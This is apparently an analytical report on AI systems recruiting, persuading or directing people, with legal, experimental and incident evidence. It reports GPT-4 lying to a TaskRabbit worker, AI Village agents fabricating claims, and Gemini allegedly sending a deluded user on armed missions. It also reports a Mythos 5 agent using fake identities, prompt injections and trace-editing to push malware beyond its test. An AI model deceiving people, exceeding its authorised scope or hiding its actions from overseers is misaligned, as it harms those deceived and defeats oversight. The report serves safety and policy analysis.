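Krook asks how English criminal law would apply if an AI agent assembled such a crime. The innocent agent principle, which protected the wife in the poisoned apple case, would also protect a worker who knew nothing of the plan. A worker who helps another person commit a crime is guilty only if they know the essential facts that make it a crime, a test the courts set out in *Johnson v Youden* in 1950.

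The principle works well when the handler is human, because guilt passes from the worker to the person who planned the crime. If the handler is an AI, guilt may pass to software, which the law treats as property that cannot form criminal intent or stand trial. Someone then has to look for a guilty human behind the AI.

Krook's introduction sets out three scenarios in which there may be no culpable human. In the first, illustrated by the pyramid scheme, a user asks for something legal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the gig workers who registered the company and booked the rooms may have thought the business was genuine.

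In the second scenario, the user is anonymous and investigators have no chat logs to show what the user wanted. The workers may be the only people the police can identify, and Krook thinks this would give the authorities a strong incentive to find a way to hold them responsible.

In the third, a team of agents gives instructions to other agents, which hire people. Krook compares it to a terrorist network divided into cells. The user may have started a long chain of events without intending the outcome. The agents may also run on models from several companies, each of which can say that it could not have predicted what the whole team would do.

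The body of the paper adds two more scenarios: a group of users acting together, and a user who deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards to commit a crime. The last is the easiest to judge, because that user is guilty under existing law.

Holding the user liable becomes harder if the agent commits a worse crime than the user wanted. Citing the 1985 decision *Chan Wing-siu*, Krook argues that the user would be liable for a crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence that a person intended to help, so fewer users may be liable than Krook assumes.

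### How large is the gap?

Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker would be liable in each of the five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one outcome and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence.

This tally makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the AI agent, which could not be liable in any scenario because the law cannot convict software. A crime also needs only one guilty person to be punishable, so the developer's innocence leaves no gap if the user goes to prison.

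The anonymous user poses a different problem, which is finding the person and the logs. If the police found both, ordinary law might well be enough. Human handlers already pose this difficulty. British law covers what El Money did, but the police still have nobody to arrest.

The real gap, which is narrower and harder to close, appears when nobody intended a crime but an agent commits one through workers who had no reason to suspect it. Krook gives real examples of agents exceeding their instructions, including a model at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training, but none of those agents hired anybody. For now, the gap is a prediction, and no such case has come to court.

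### Proposed reforms

Krook rejects prosecuting the AI system itself. If a court banned one copy of a model, the user could start another. Banning the whole model would also ban copies that had done nothing wrong. Krook also doubts that punishment means anything to a system without a body or a sense of guilt.

Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge. Under strict liability, a person can be guilty without intending harm or being careless. Krook models this on the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible if it escapes. An agent known to lack safeguards might count as dangerous in the same way. Krook also acknowledges that an agent may misbehave for the first time without warning, in which case its user could not have known that it was dangerous.

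Krook would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. This would help prosecutors when a user releases an agent but the resulting crime is hard to trace back to the user. It could also catch safety researchers, who bypass safeguards to find weaknesses, so the law would need to exempt them or require harmful intent.

Krook thinks developers should face strict liability when their systems endanger society as a whole, as chemical manufacturers do when they pollute a river. A company could also be at fault because of how it works, even if no employee intended harm. Australian courts already infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. By that reasoning, a developer that released an agent without testing it could be reckless as an organisation. Developers would answer that people keep finding new ways around safeguards despite years of research. Strict liability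 would punish careful companies as well as negligent ones, but it would also give both a reason to do more to prevent harm.

The proposals for workers are the most doubtful. Krook suggests that workers may come to have a duty to check that an agent's orders are lawful, and includes them among those strictly liable for well-known risks. A duty to question a large, unexplained money transfer seems fair. But workers on RentAHuman often cannot tell who hired them, or even whether the customer is human, and many tasks pay less than $10. Strict liability would fall on the people with the least information, who are also the easiest to find. It would also weaken the innocent agent principle in cases where workers need its protection.

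A simpler safeguard is to require a person to approve what an agent does. Krook is sceptical, because agents make hundreds of small decisions and reviewing them all would slow the technology drastically. Hiring is easier to single out for review, since it happens less often than most of those decisions and costs money. Mehta and Deshkumar propose human approval for postings above a certain level of risk, accurate labels for automated customers, and a rule that customers cannot cancel payment after workers have applied. Approval could stop a misaligned or hijacked agent from hiring people unnoticed, but it would not stop a user who wants the crime to happen.

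## Trials in which AI systems managed or persuaded people

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI agent or a person wrote a listing on RentAHuman. This is clearer in open, lawful trials, because the organisers know which model they used and what help they gave it. Nobody in these trials asked an AI system to do anything criminal, but the trials can still show how well an AI system recruits strangers, instructs them and gets them to act.

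### The TaskRabbit test

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had told a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, that it had a vision impairment. ARC Evals, the research group that ran the evaluation and has since been renamed METR, later published the log in *The TaskRabbit example*.

Staff arranged much of the test. They told GPT-4 to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out. They gave the model a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250. GPT-4 had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text.

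GPT-4 wrote the advertisement, offered $20, picked a worker and gave him instructions. He opened the account within minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in to check it, another CAPTCHA appeared, and the model chose to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent him a screenshot, and he solved the puzzle. When GPT-4 needed him to solve a second one, he asked, half joking, whether it was a robot.

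The published prompt contained no instructions on how GPT-4 should answer the worker. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told him it had a vision impairment. He sent the second solution five minutes later. GPT-4 gave him five stars and a 10 percent tip before trying the solution, and by then the puzzle had timed out. The researcher ended the test to avoid bothering him further.

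GPT-4 therefore came up with the false excuse itself, but not the plan to hire someone. ARC Evals allowed the hints so that it could explore what slightly better models might do. The test shows that a 2023 model could keep a stranger cooperating for about an hour on easy, paid work, even after he became suspicious.

### Events organised by AI agents

AI Village is a public experiment in which the group AI Digest gives several AI agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. In May 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear it, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

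By then the four agents were running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They wrote the story, made slides and a sign-up form, and advertised the event on Twitter. They also wasted weeks looking for a venue, using a budget o3 had made up. Then o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents spent four days searching for it, although several people told them it had never existed.

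People helped the agents throughout. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) records that staff eventually told the agents to forget about venues and pick a park, and that viewers taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory. In those early months, any viewer could write in the group chat. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, viewers got the agents unstuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them.

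The agents also needed someone to read the story aloud. Larissa Schiavo, who worked for an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, volunteered the day before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied within 15 minutes with the place, the time and a description of her role. She then sent three emails, but the agents were offline and didn't answer. She went to the park anyway, with her own internet connection, and received the slides less than an hour before the start. When the story reached a dead end, she told the agents in the chat and they edited the slides while the audience waited.

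In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo explains that she agreed mostly out of curiosity and because she takes her promises seriously. The title comes from the agents' notes, which listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE" when she was slow to reply. She thought the flattery was probably unintentional, but it briefly worked on her. She knew most of the audience, and many of them were interested in AI safety. Few groups would have been more willing to take part, but the event still depended on a volunteer who filled the gaps in her instructions.

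After AI Digest closed the chat to viewers, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed themselves. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky reports that staff had to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. In other projects, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the other addresses did not exist.

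The staff then checked 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Agents also made false claims that served their goals with no sign of such an intention, so a monitor that looks only for stated plans to deceive would miss some false claims.

Newer models still relied on human allies in 2026. In February a group of agents that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 tried to get parks cleaned in New York and San Francisco. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* records that 13 volunteers signed up, although nobody answered the agents' formal requests for helpers. A woman called Alice found the project online, publicised it on Tumblr and brought a group of her own. The agents' documents gave an address three miles from the right park until one of them noticed the mistake. The agents postponed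 the San Francisco clean-up, partly because the city wanted three to four weeks' notice.

In June, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 took six days to plan an evening event in San Francisco. AI Digest assigned Schiavo to help this time. She proposed the venues, signed the rental agreement, bought supplies and hosted the event. More than 70 people said they would come and 15 did, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026). During the event, Kimi K2.6 missed its cues and Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer one. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent identified it as a utility knife, another as a piece of cloth or strap, and a third as a blank white rectangle. Language models wrote the summaries of both 2026 projects, and AI Digest warns that the summaries may contain errors.

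The agents had become much faster at planning, but no better at drawing a crowd. They also raised less money for charity in 2026 ($510) than in 2025 (about $2,000), even though the models were stronger. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to fewer people watching, since viewers had been the main donors. Some of the early success probably came from novelty, which a handler could not count on.

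### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has let AI agents hire employees. Its shop, Andon Market, opened there in April 2026, managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit, according to the Retail Owners Institute.

Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna also sets prices and deals with suppliers, while the staff greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

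Luna made basic mistakes as a manager. It scheduled nobody to work on the shop's second day and "routinely overpromised", according to Moneywise. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that it also placed large, unnecessary orders. How much human help Luna had is less clear. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without people, and consulting a human "Board" when it gets stuck, but a model's description of its own independence is weak evidence.

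The company's café in Stockholm also opened in April, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. A member of Andon Labs' staff told Euronews (2026) that Mona applied for permits, advertised the jobs on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed applicants by phone and hired the baristas. The phone interviews are a clear advance on June 2025, when the AI Village agents could not call a library. Bhatt mentions another agent that reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients.

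According to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". By early May, the café had taken in a little over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026).

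The baristas could correct Mona because they knew what the café was for and could see the kitchen. An unwitting proxy might carry out a mistaken instruction as written.

### Changing opinions

Experiments on persuasion give more reliable numbers than these trials, because they compare people who talked to a persuasive AI system with similar people who did not. The strongest recent experiments come from a group at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions.

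*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group discussed a neutral topic. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

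The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

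The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

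Most of the change had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Getting people to do something small

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, talking to one of 18 professional canvassers, or having a neutral chat. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the neutral chat, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

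*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI made people more likely to sign real petitions. The study collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. After a conversation averaging about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate page and sign a petition with their name and email address. The AI conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The later round used newer models, but also different prompts and some different petitions, so the increase does not measure progress in the models.

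Changing people's opinions and getting them to act were fairly separate effects. The versions of the AI conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, although the comparison covers too few versions (15 in the first round and eight in the second) to rule out a moderate link. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still worked.

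The AI conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but produced signatures mainly among existing supporters. An AI handler might get more people to act by finding sympathisers, as Islamic State's online coaches did, than by converting opponents.

### Costly and illegal acts

No ethical experiment can test whether a chatbot could persuade someone to burn a car. Signing a petition takes a few minutes, and donors in the canvassing experiment gave away at most a pound they had just earned, whereas an arsonist risks years in prison and may kill someone. A 20-point rise in signatures is not a sound basis for estimating the chance of arson, especially since changes of opinion did not reliably predict even whether people would sign.

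The experiments could overstate the danger because participants were paid for their attention. The opinion conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people give an unknown account that much time. The experiments could also understate the danger because they measure average effects, while a handler who writes to thousands of people needs only one or two to agree. The most easily influenced people may not be those who sign up for surveys. The conversations were also too short to show what happens when someone forms a delusional attachment to a chatbot over a long period.

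The persuasion experiments also didn't offer people money for the act itself, which was El Money's main inducement in London. For acts that involve serious risk or sacrifice, the cases with human handlers are better evidence than any persuasion experiment, although they don't show how many people refuse.

### How much of a handler's work can current models do?

Current models can find people for lawful work by advertising a job, screening applicants and interviewing them by phone. They have been less successful when contacting strangers who were not looking for a job, as the unanswered requests for park volunteers suggest. No trial has tested whether a model could find people willing to commit a crime without also attracting the police.

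AI systems can get people to agree to a paid job or a small favour. They can also explain a task clearly enough for a person to carry it out, but someone else often has to catch their errors, as with the wrong park address and the eggs.

Checking the result is the least proven of the five stages. GPT-4 could test an account by logging in to it, but a model usually has to judge a physical result from a photograph or a worker's report. The agents that could not recognise a coat hanger were working with people who wanted them to succeed, and none of these trials tested whether a model would notice a faked result.

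Models can make payments when someone gives them a card. It is unclear whether a model could keep a worker's loyalty by itself, because the staff in Andon Labs' shop get their wages and legal protection from the company, and would still have a human employer if Luna stopped making sense.

People also supplied the bank accounts, lease and signature on a rental agreement that the agents could not easily get for themselves. A criminal misusing a model could provide equivalents, so the trials are a reasonable guide to what a criminal might get from a model that agreed to help. A misaligned model would have to obtain these things without its user or developer noticing, and none of the trials asked a model to do that.

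## The Gemini conversations in the Gavalas lawsuit

A lawsuit against Google concerns much longer conversations with an AI system than any in the persuasion experiments. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, talked to Google's chatbot, Gemini, for about two months in 2025. According to the complaint, he came to believe that Gemini was conscious and captive, went armed to a site near Miami airport on its instructions, and left when the truck he expected did not appear. He died by suicide days later, on 2 October. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026.

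### What the complaint alleges

Gavalas began in August with ordinary requests about shopping, travel and video games, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, which describes the complaint. On 12 August he started using Gemini Live, a voice mode that responds to emotion in the user's voice. The next day Google introduced a feature that let Gemini remember past conversations. Two days after that, Gavalas upgraded to a $250-a-month plan that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's strongest model. The complaint alleges that the chatbot took on a persona he had not asked for and began to talk as if they were a couple in love.

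The lawsuit also alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from "digital captivity" (quoted in Wallman, *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*). Gemini allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was working for a foreign intelligence service. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that when Gavalas sent Gemini a photograph of a car's number plate, it claimed to look up the plate and replied that the agents had followed him home.

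Gavalas made the first trip on 29 September. Gemini had allegedly told him that a truck would bring a humanoid robot to a storage site near the airport, that the robot would be its body, and that he should destroy the truck and leave no witnesses. No truck came, and he went home. On 1 October, the complaint alleges, Gemini sent him back to the same site to fetch a medical mannequin, which it now described as its body, but that attempt also failed. Gemini then allegedly encouraged him to believe that he could join it by dying.

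### Google's reply

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* offers sympathies to the family and says that the company designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. It says that Google's models generally do well in such conversations but are not perfect, and that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A spokesperson also told reporters that the conversations were a long fantasy role-play, which the published statement does not say. The complaint alleges that when Gavalas asked Gemini in August whether they were role-playing, it said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response".

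The transcripts give each side some support. The complaint quotes only parts of them, but the chat logs Joel Gavalas found ran to 2,000 printed pages, and the Wall Street Journal reviewed transcripts. Jargon (2026), in *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, reports that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model taking part in a fictional role-play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story resumed each time. In their last conversation, Gemini directed him to a hotline a couple of times, although it had urged him on earlier the same day.

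According to NDTV, the newspaper's later analysis found more than 4,700 messages, over 1,000 of them in a single day. Gemini tried to intervene at least 12 times. When it dropped the persona, Gavalas became distressed and steered the conversation back to the story, and Gemini often resumed it.

As of the last available record, the case was at an early stage and no court had tested the allegations. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists a first case management conference for 2 June 2026 and no answer or motion from Google as of April.

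### How much of a handler's work did Gemini do?

If the complaint is accurate, Gemini did two parts of a handler's job by gaining Gavalas's agreement and giving him the task. It did not have to find him, because he came to it as a paying customer.

He agreed out of fear and because of a bond that he experienced as a marriage. The alleged warnings about his father would have strengthened that bond by giving him a reason to distrust someone he saw every day at work. His father, Joel Gavalas, told Jargon that his son once mentioned that Gemini had convinced him AI could be real. Joel found this odd but not alarming. In late September, his son suddenly quit his job in the family business and stopped responding.

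The task was specific enough for Gavalas to act on because it included a real place and an object to look for. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, argues that the real addresses helped convince Gavalas, because an address with no building might have shown him that the story was invented. But NDTV reports that Gemini named real companies and places at his request. If so, he helped write his own instructions, which people directed by a human handler rarely do.

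Gemini never checked its instructions or their results against reality. El Money, the handler in the London arson case, refused to pay for a two-second film and searched the news for reports of the fires. Gemini had only what Gavalas told and showed it, and it treated its own inventions as facts. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* reports that when no truck came, Gemini attributed this to surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security. When a door code it had supplied did not work, it told him the mission had been compromised and he should withdraw. A human handler might have learned from these failures that the information was wrong, but Gemini presented each one as further proof of a conspiracy.

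Gemini offered no payment either. Gavalas was paying Google, and the only reward on offer was a life together.

There is also no good evidence that Gemini had a plan of its own. No published account suggests that the robot or the mannequin existed, so even a successful mission would have gained it nothing. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because AI systems sometimes pursue things they have made up, as the AI Village agents did with their invented mailing list. However, those agents kept working towards a goal their organisers had given them. Gemini was answering one man's messages, and it broke off several times to say that the story was fiction, which is hard to reconcile with a steady purpose.

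### Deluded proxies

Some ordinary safeguards are weaker when a proxy is deluded rather than unwitting. Petro Pochynok did not know what he had been hired to film in London, and he ran away as soon as he saw the fire. According to the complaint, Gavalas understood that he was being sent to commit violence, but his false beliefs about the world made it seem necessary, so knowing what the task involved did not stop him.

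In the earlier British case of Jaswant Singh Chail, the Replika chatbot encouraged his existing plan to kill the Queen. In the Gavalas case, Gemini allegedly also supplied the enemy and the mission. That would be a much larger contribution, although the difference would be smaller if Gavalas asked for the locations and kept returning to the story after Gemini had tried to leave it.

The cases also differ in the danger to other people. Chail's intended victim was real and well guarded. Gavalas was waiting at a real storage site for an imaginary delivery, and an unrelated truck could have arrived while he was there. The conversations could therefore have endangered its driver even if nobody wanted that person dead.

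In another lawsuit, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. As in Chail's case, the target was someone already in the user's life or thoughts.

### Role-play, product fault or direction?

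Google's description of the conversations as role-play plausibly explains how the text came about. A language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far. After weeks of messages about spies and captivity, another mission is a likely continuation, and a memory feature can carry the story from one chat to the next. A model with no aim could therefore produce orders that read like a handler's. The description is weaker as a defence, because role-play is only safe if the user knows it is role-play. Gavalas apparently no longer knew this, and Gemini's alleged answer in August would have misled him about whether the conversation was role-play.

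The complaint alleges that Google built Gemini to put following instructions and staying in character ahead of safety, and that the emotional voice mode and other features drew Gavalas in. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Chow that guardrails seem to weaken as conversations get longer. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns against the rapid development of AI, said that Google had not tested Gemini 2.5 for manipulation or psychosis. According to Fortune (2026), Google has pointed to an outside evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm. But Gemini 3 is a later model than the one Gavalas used, so we can infer little about his case from that result.

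Even if the product was faulty, its share of the blame would be hard to measure. Edelson and the family say Gavalas had no history of mental illness, but he was going through a divorce, had stopped paying his mortgage, and faced a charge of domestic violence against his wife, to which he had pleaded not guilty. Any of these could have made him more vulnerable. Edelson suggests the divorce was one reason Gavalas's conversations with Gemini became more intimate, so the complaint's theory does not require Gemini to have been the only cause.

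Chow's article calls Gemini Gavalas's "handler", and Edelson told Chow that the missions set this case apart from his other lawsuits against AI companies. The word "handler" fairly describes the behaviour, since an AI system gave instructions and a person acted on them in the physical world. It would be misleading if it implied that Gemini wanted something and used Gavalas to get it. Miller calls the case "a fundamental alignment problem", and Gemini's conduct fits a broad definition of misalignment, since neither Google nor, at the start, Gavalas intended it. But repairing a model that drifts into whatever story a user brings is a different problem from retraining one that has a hidden goal.

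The three descriptions are therefore partly compatible. A design fault could have caused Gemini to continue a role-play that in effect directed a man towards violence. The descriptions still differ on who led the story, whether a reasonable design would have stopped it, and whether anything in the model was aiming at the outcome.

### What evidence would settle it

The full transcripts, in order, should show who introduced each part of the story. Published accounts differ on some small points. Jargon reports that Gavalas named the chatbot Xia, but according to AI Law Wiki's summary of the complaint, the chatbot started using the name itself. It matters much more who introduced the captivity, the weapons and the first mission. The role-play account becomes stronger if Gavalas proposed them and Gemini elaborated, but hard to defend if Gemini proposed them to a man who was asking for reassurance.

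Researchers could also rerun parts of the conversation by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the transcript up to a chosen point, such as the message before the first mission, and generating the next reply many times. They could then remove the stored memories, or replace Gavalas's next message with one that expressed doubt. If Gemini rarely assigned missions without the memories, that would suggest the memory feature contributed. If it still assigned them when the user was frightened or sceptical, that would suggest a broader fault in the model. Testing other companies' models on the same text would show whether Gemini was unusually prone to this. Google would probably have to help, because an exact test needs the original version of the model and any hidden instructions it was given.

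Showing that Gemini had an aim of its own would require evidence from outside these conversations. Examples would be Gemini telling many users that it was captive when they had never raised the idea, or using tools to try to free itself without being asked. One man's transcript cannot show either. A record of the model's reasoning might help, but the absence of a stated intention would prove little, since the AI Village agents made false claims without stating that they intended to.

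### The 38 flags

The complaint alleges that Gavalas's messages about self-harm and violence produced 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google. The Miami Herald reports that this happened over five weeks. The complaint also alleges that Google never restricted his account, even after he uploaded photographs of weapons and a video of himself crying.

Some accounts go further and say that no person at Google looked at the conversations. IBTimes UK reports this as an allegation in the complaint, while Fortune quotes the complaint's words "no human ever intervened". These claims differ, because a reviewer could have read a flagged message and decided to do nothing. The family's lawyer told the Associated Press it was unclear whether the worst conversations had ever been flagged to human reviewers. The allegation that nobody reviewed them therefore seems to be partly inferred from the fact that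 nobody acted.

The same passage of the complaint says that "no self-harm detection was triggered", which seems to conflict with 38 flags for self-harm and violence. The lawyers may mean that the flags were only labels in a log and triggered no further response. Google has not publicly explained what a "sensitive query" flag is. In its statement, Google does not mention the flags, and it responds to the broader charge of inaction by citing the hotline referrals.

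It is hard to judge how strong a warning the 38 flags were without knowing what triggers one. They would amount to less than 1 percent of the 4,700 messages. If hardly any users collect that many in a month, Google had a strong signal for weeks, but the count alone would not have distinguished Gavalas from other users if a novelist writing a thriller can collect as many. Google could settle this by publishing how many accounts reach that level and what share of them are found on review to involve real danger.

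Joel Gavalas describes the end as a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). A reviewer who saw the first mission only after it happened would have had about three days to respond. Acting on the earlier flags would have given the reviewer more time, but the evidence would have been weaker.

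A hotline referral reaches only the user, so it relies on the user's own failing judgement. A flag can reach someone else, who could pause the account or, depending on the company's rules, contact the authorities. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that no court rulings yet establish how chatbot developers should respond to conversations like these. Lior said a court will eventually have to decide whether developers owe their users a duty to raise a flag.

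## An AI agent that tried to deceive a software maintainer

It is hard to say whether Gemini had an aim in its conversations with Jonathan Gavalas, but the aim is much clearer in an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered in July 2026. AISI had given a group of AI agents a hacking exercise. One of them, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, needed a stranger to approve some malicious code. It invented several people to persuade the stranger, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

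The stranger refused, and nothing physical happened. But the incident is direct evidence that an AI model can try to use people to achieve a goal without being told to.

### The test

AISI's *Incident Report* says the exercise took place on two "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. An agent had to find a protected piece of data in the network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

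AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The public cannot get the models in this form.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent did something on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one run. The other five models took none.

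Mythos 5 therefore went beyond the test in about one run in five, but that is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would do so. One agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left, so the ten runs were not independent.

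### Seeking a maintainer's approval

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source software project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent tried to get malicious code into one of these projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that after its attempts within the rules had failed, the agent noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub. It searched for a project that the machine might be downloading, but picked the wrong one, whose developers had nothing to do with the test. The maintainer's approval would probably not have brought the agent any closer to the data.

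The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the agent switched to Danish to deceive a Danish speaker. Some of its messages contained prompt injections meant to hijack other people's AI coding assistants.

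When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent used its first account to deny it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and thanked that reviewer from the first account. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned the timing so that the second account's support would not look coordinated. The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it seem harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The sequence lasted 34.5 hours.

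This is a big step up from the 2023 TaskRabbit test, in which staff told GPT-4 to hire somebody and it made up one excuse when a worker asked it a question. Mythos 5 worked out for itself that it needed a person's agreement, chose the person, and kept up several false identities after being challenged.

### How AISI noticed, and what stopped the agent

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, the traffic looked strange because the agents already had legitimate internet access. Staff found the malicious change on GitHub, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

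The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice but agreed that it should have had proper monitoring from the start.

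People outside AISI had already prevented the worst of the harm. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment made for that purpose. The code ran on that person's machine and the agent briefly had access to the environment, but the isolation contained it. Risky Bulletin reports that the model's guardrails also sometimes stopped it from hacking more extensively.

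AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned the tests. By the start of October it could resume most of them.

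### How close was this to a handler's work?

The agent got further than Gemini did with the first stage of a handler's work, because it looked for people and chose whom to approach. It could also check the result on GitHub, which shows whether a maintainer has accepted a change, so the agent did not need anything like the films that El Money demanded from London.

But the agent asked for very little. Maintainers routinely consider changes from strangers, and approving one takes a few clicks. The agent offered no money, built no lasting relationship, and did not ask anyone to go anywhere or carry anything. It spent a day and a half on the attempt and relied on invented colleagues, whereas El Money kept Roman Lavrynovych working for months and Islamic State's coaches could draw on a shared cause.

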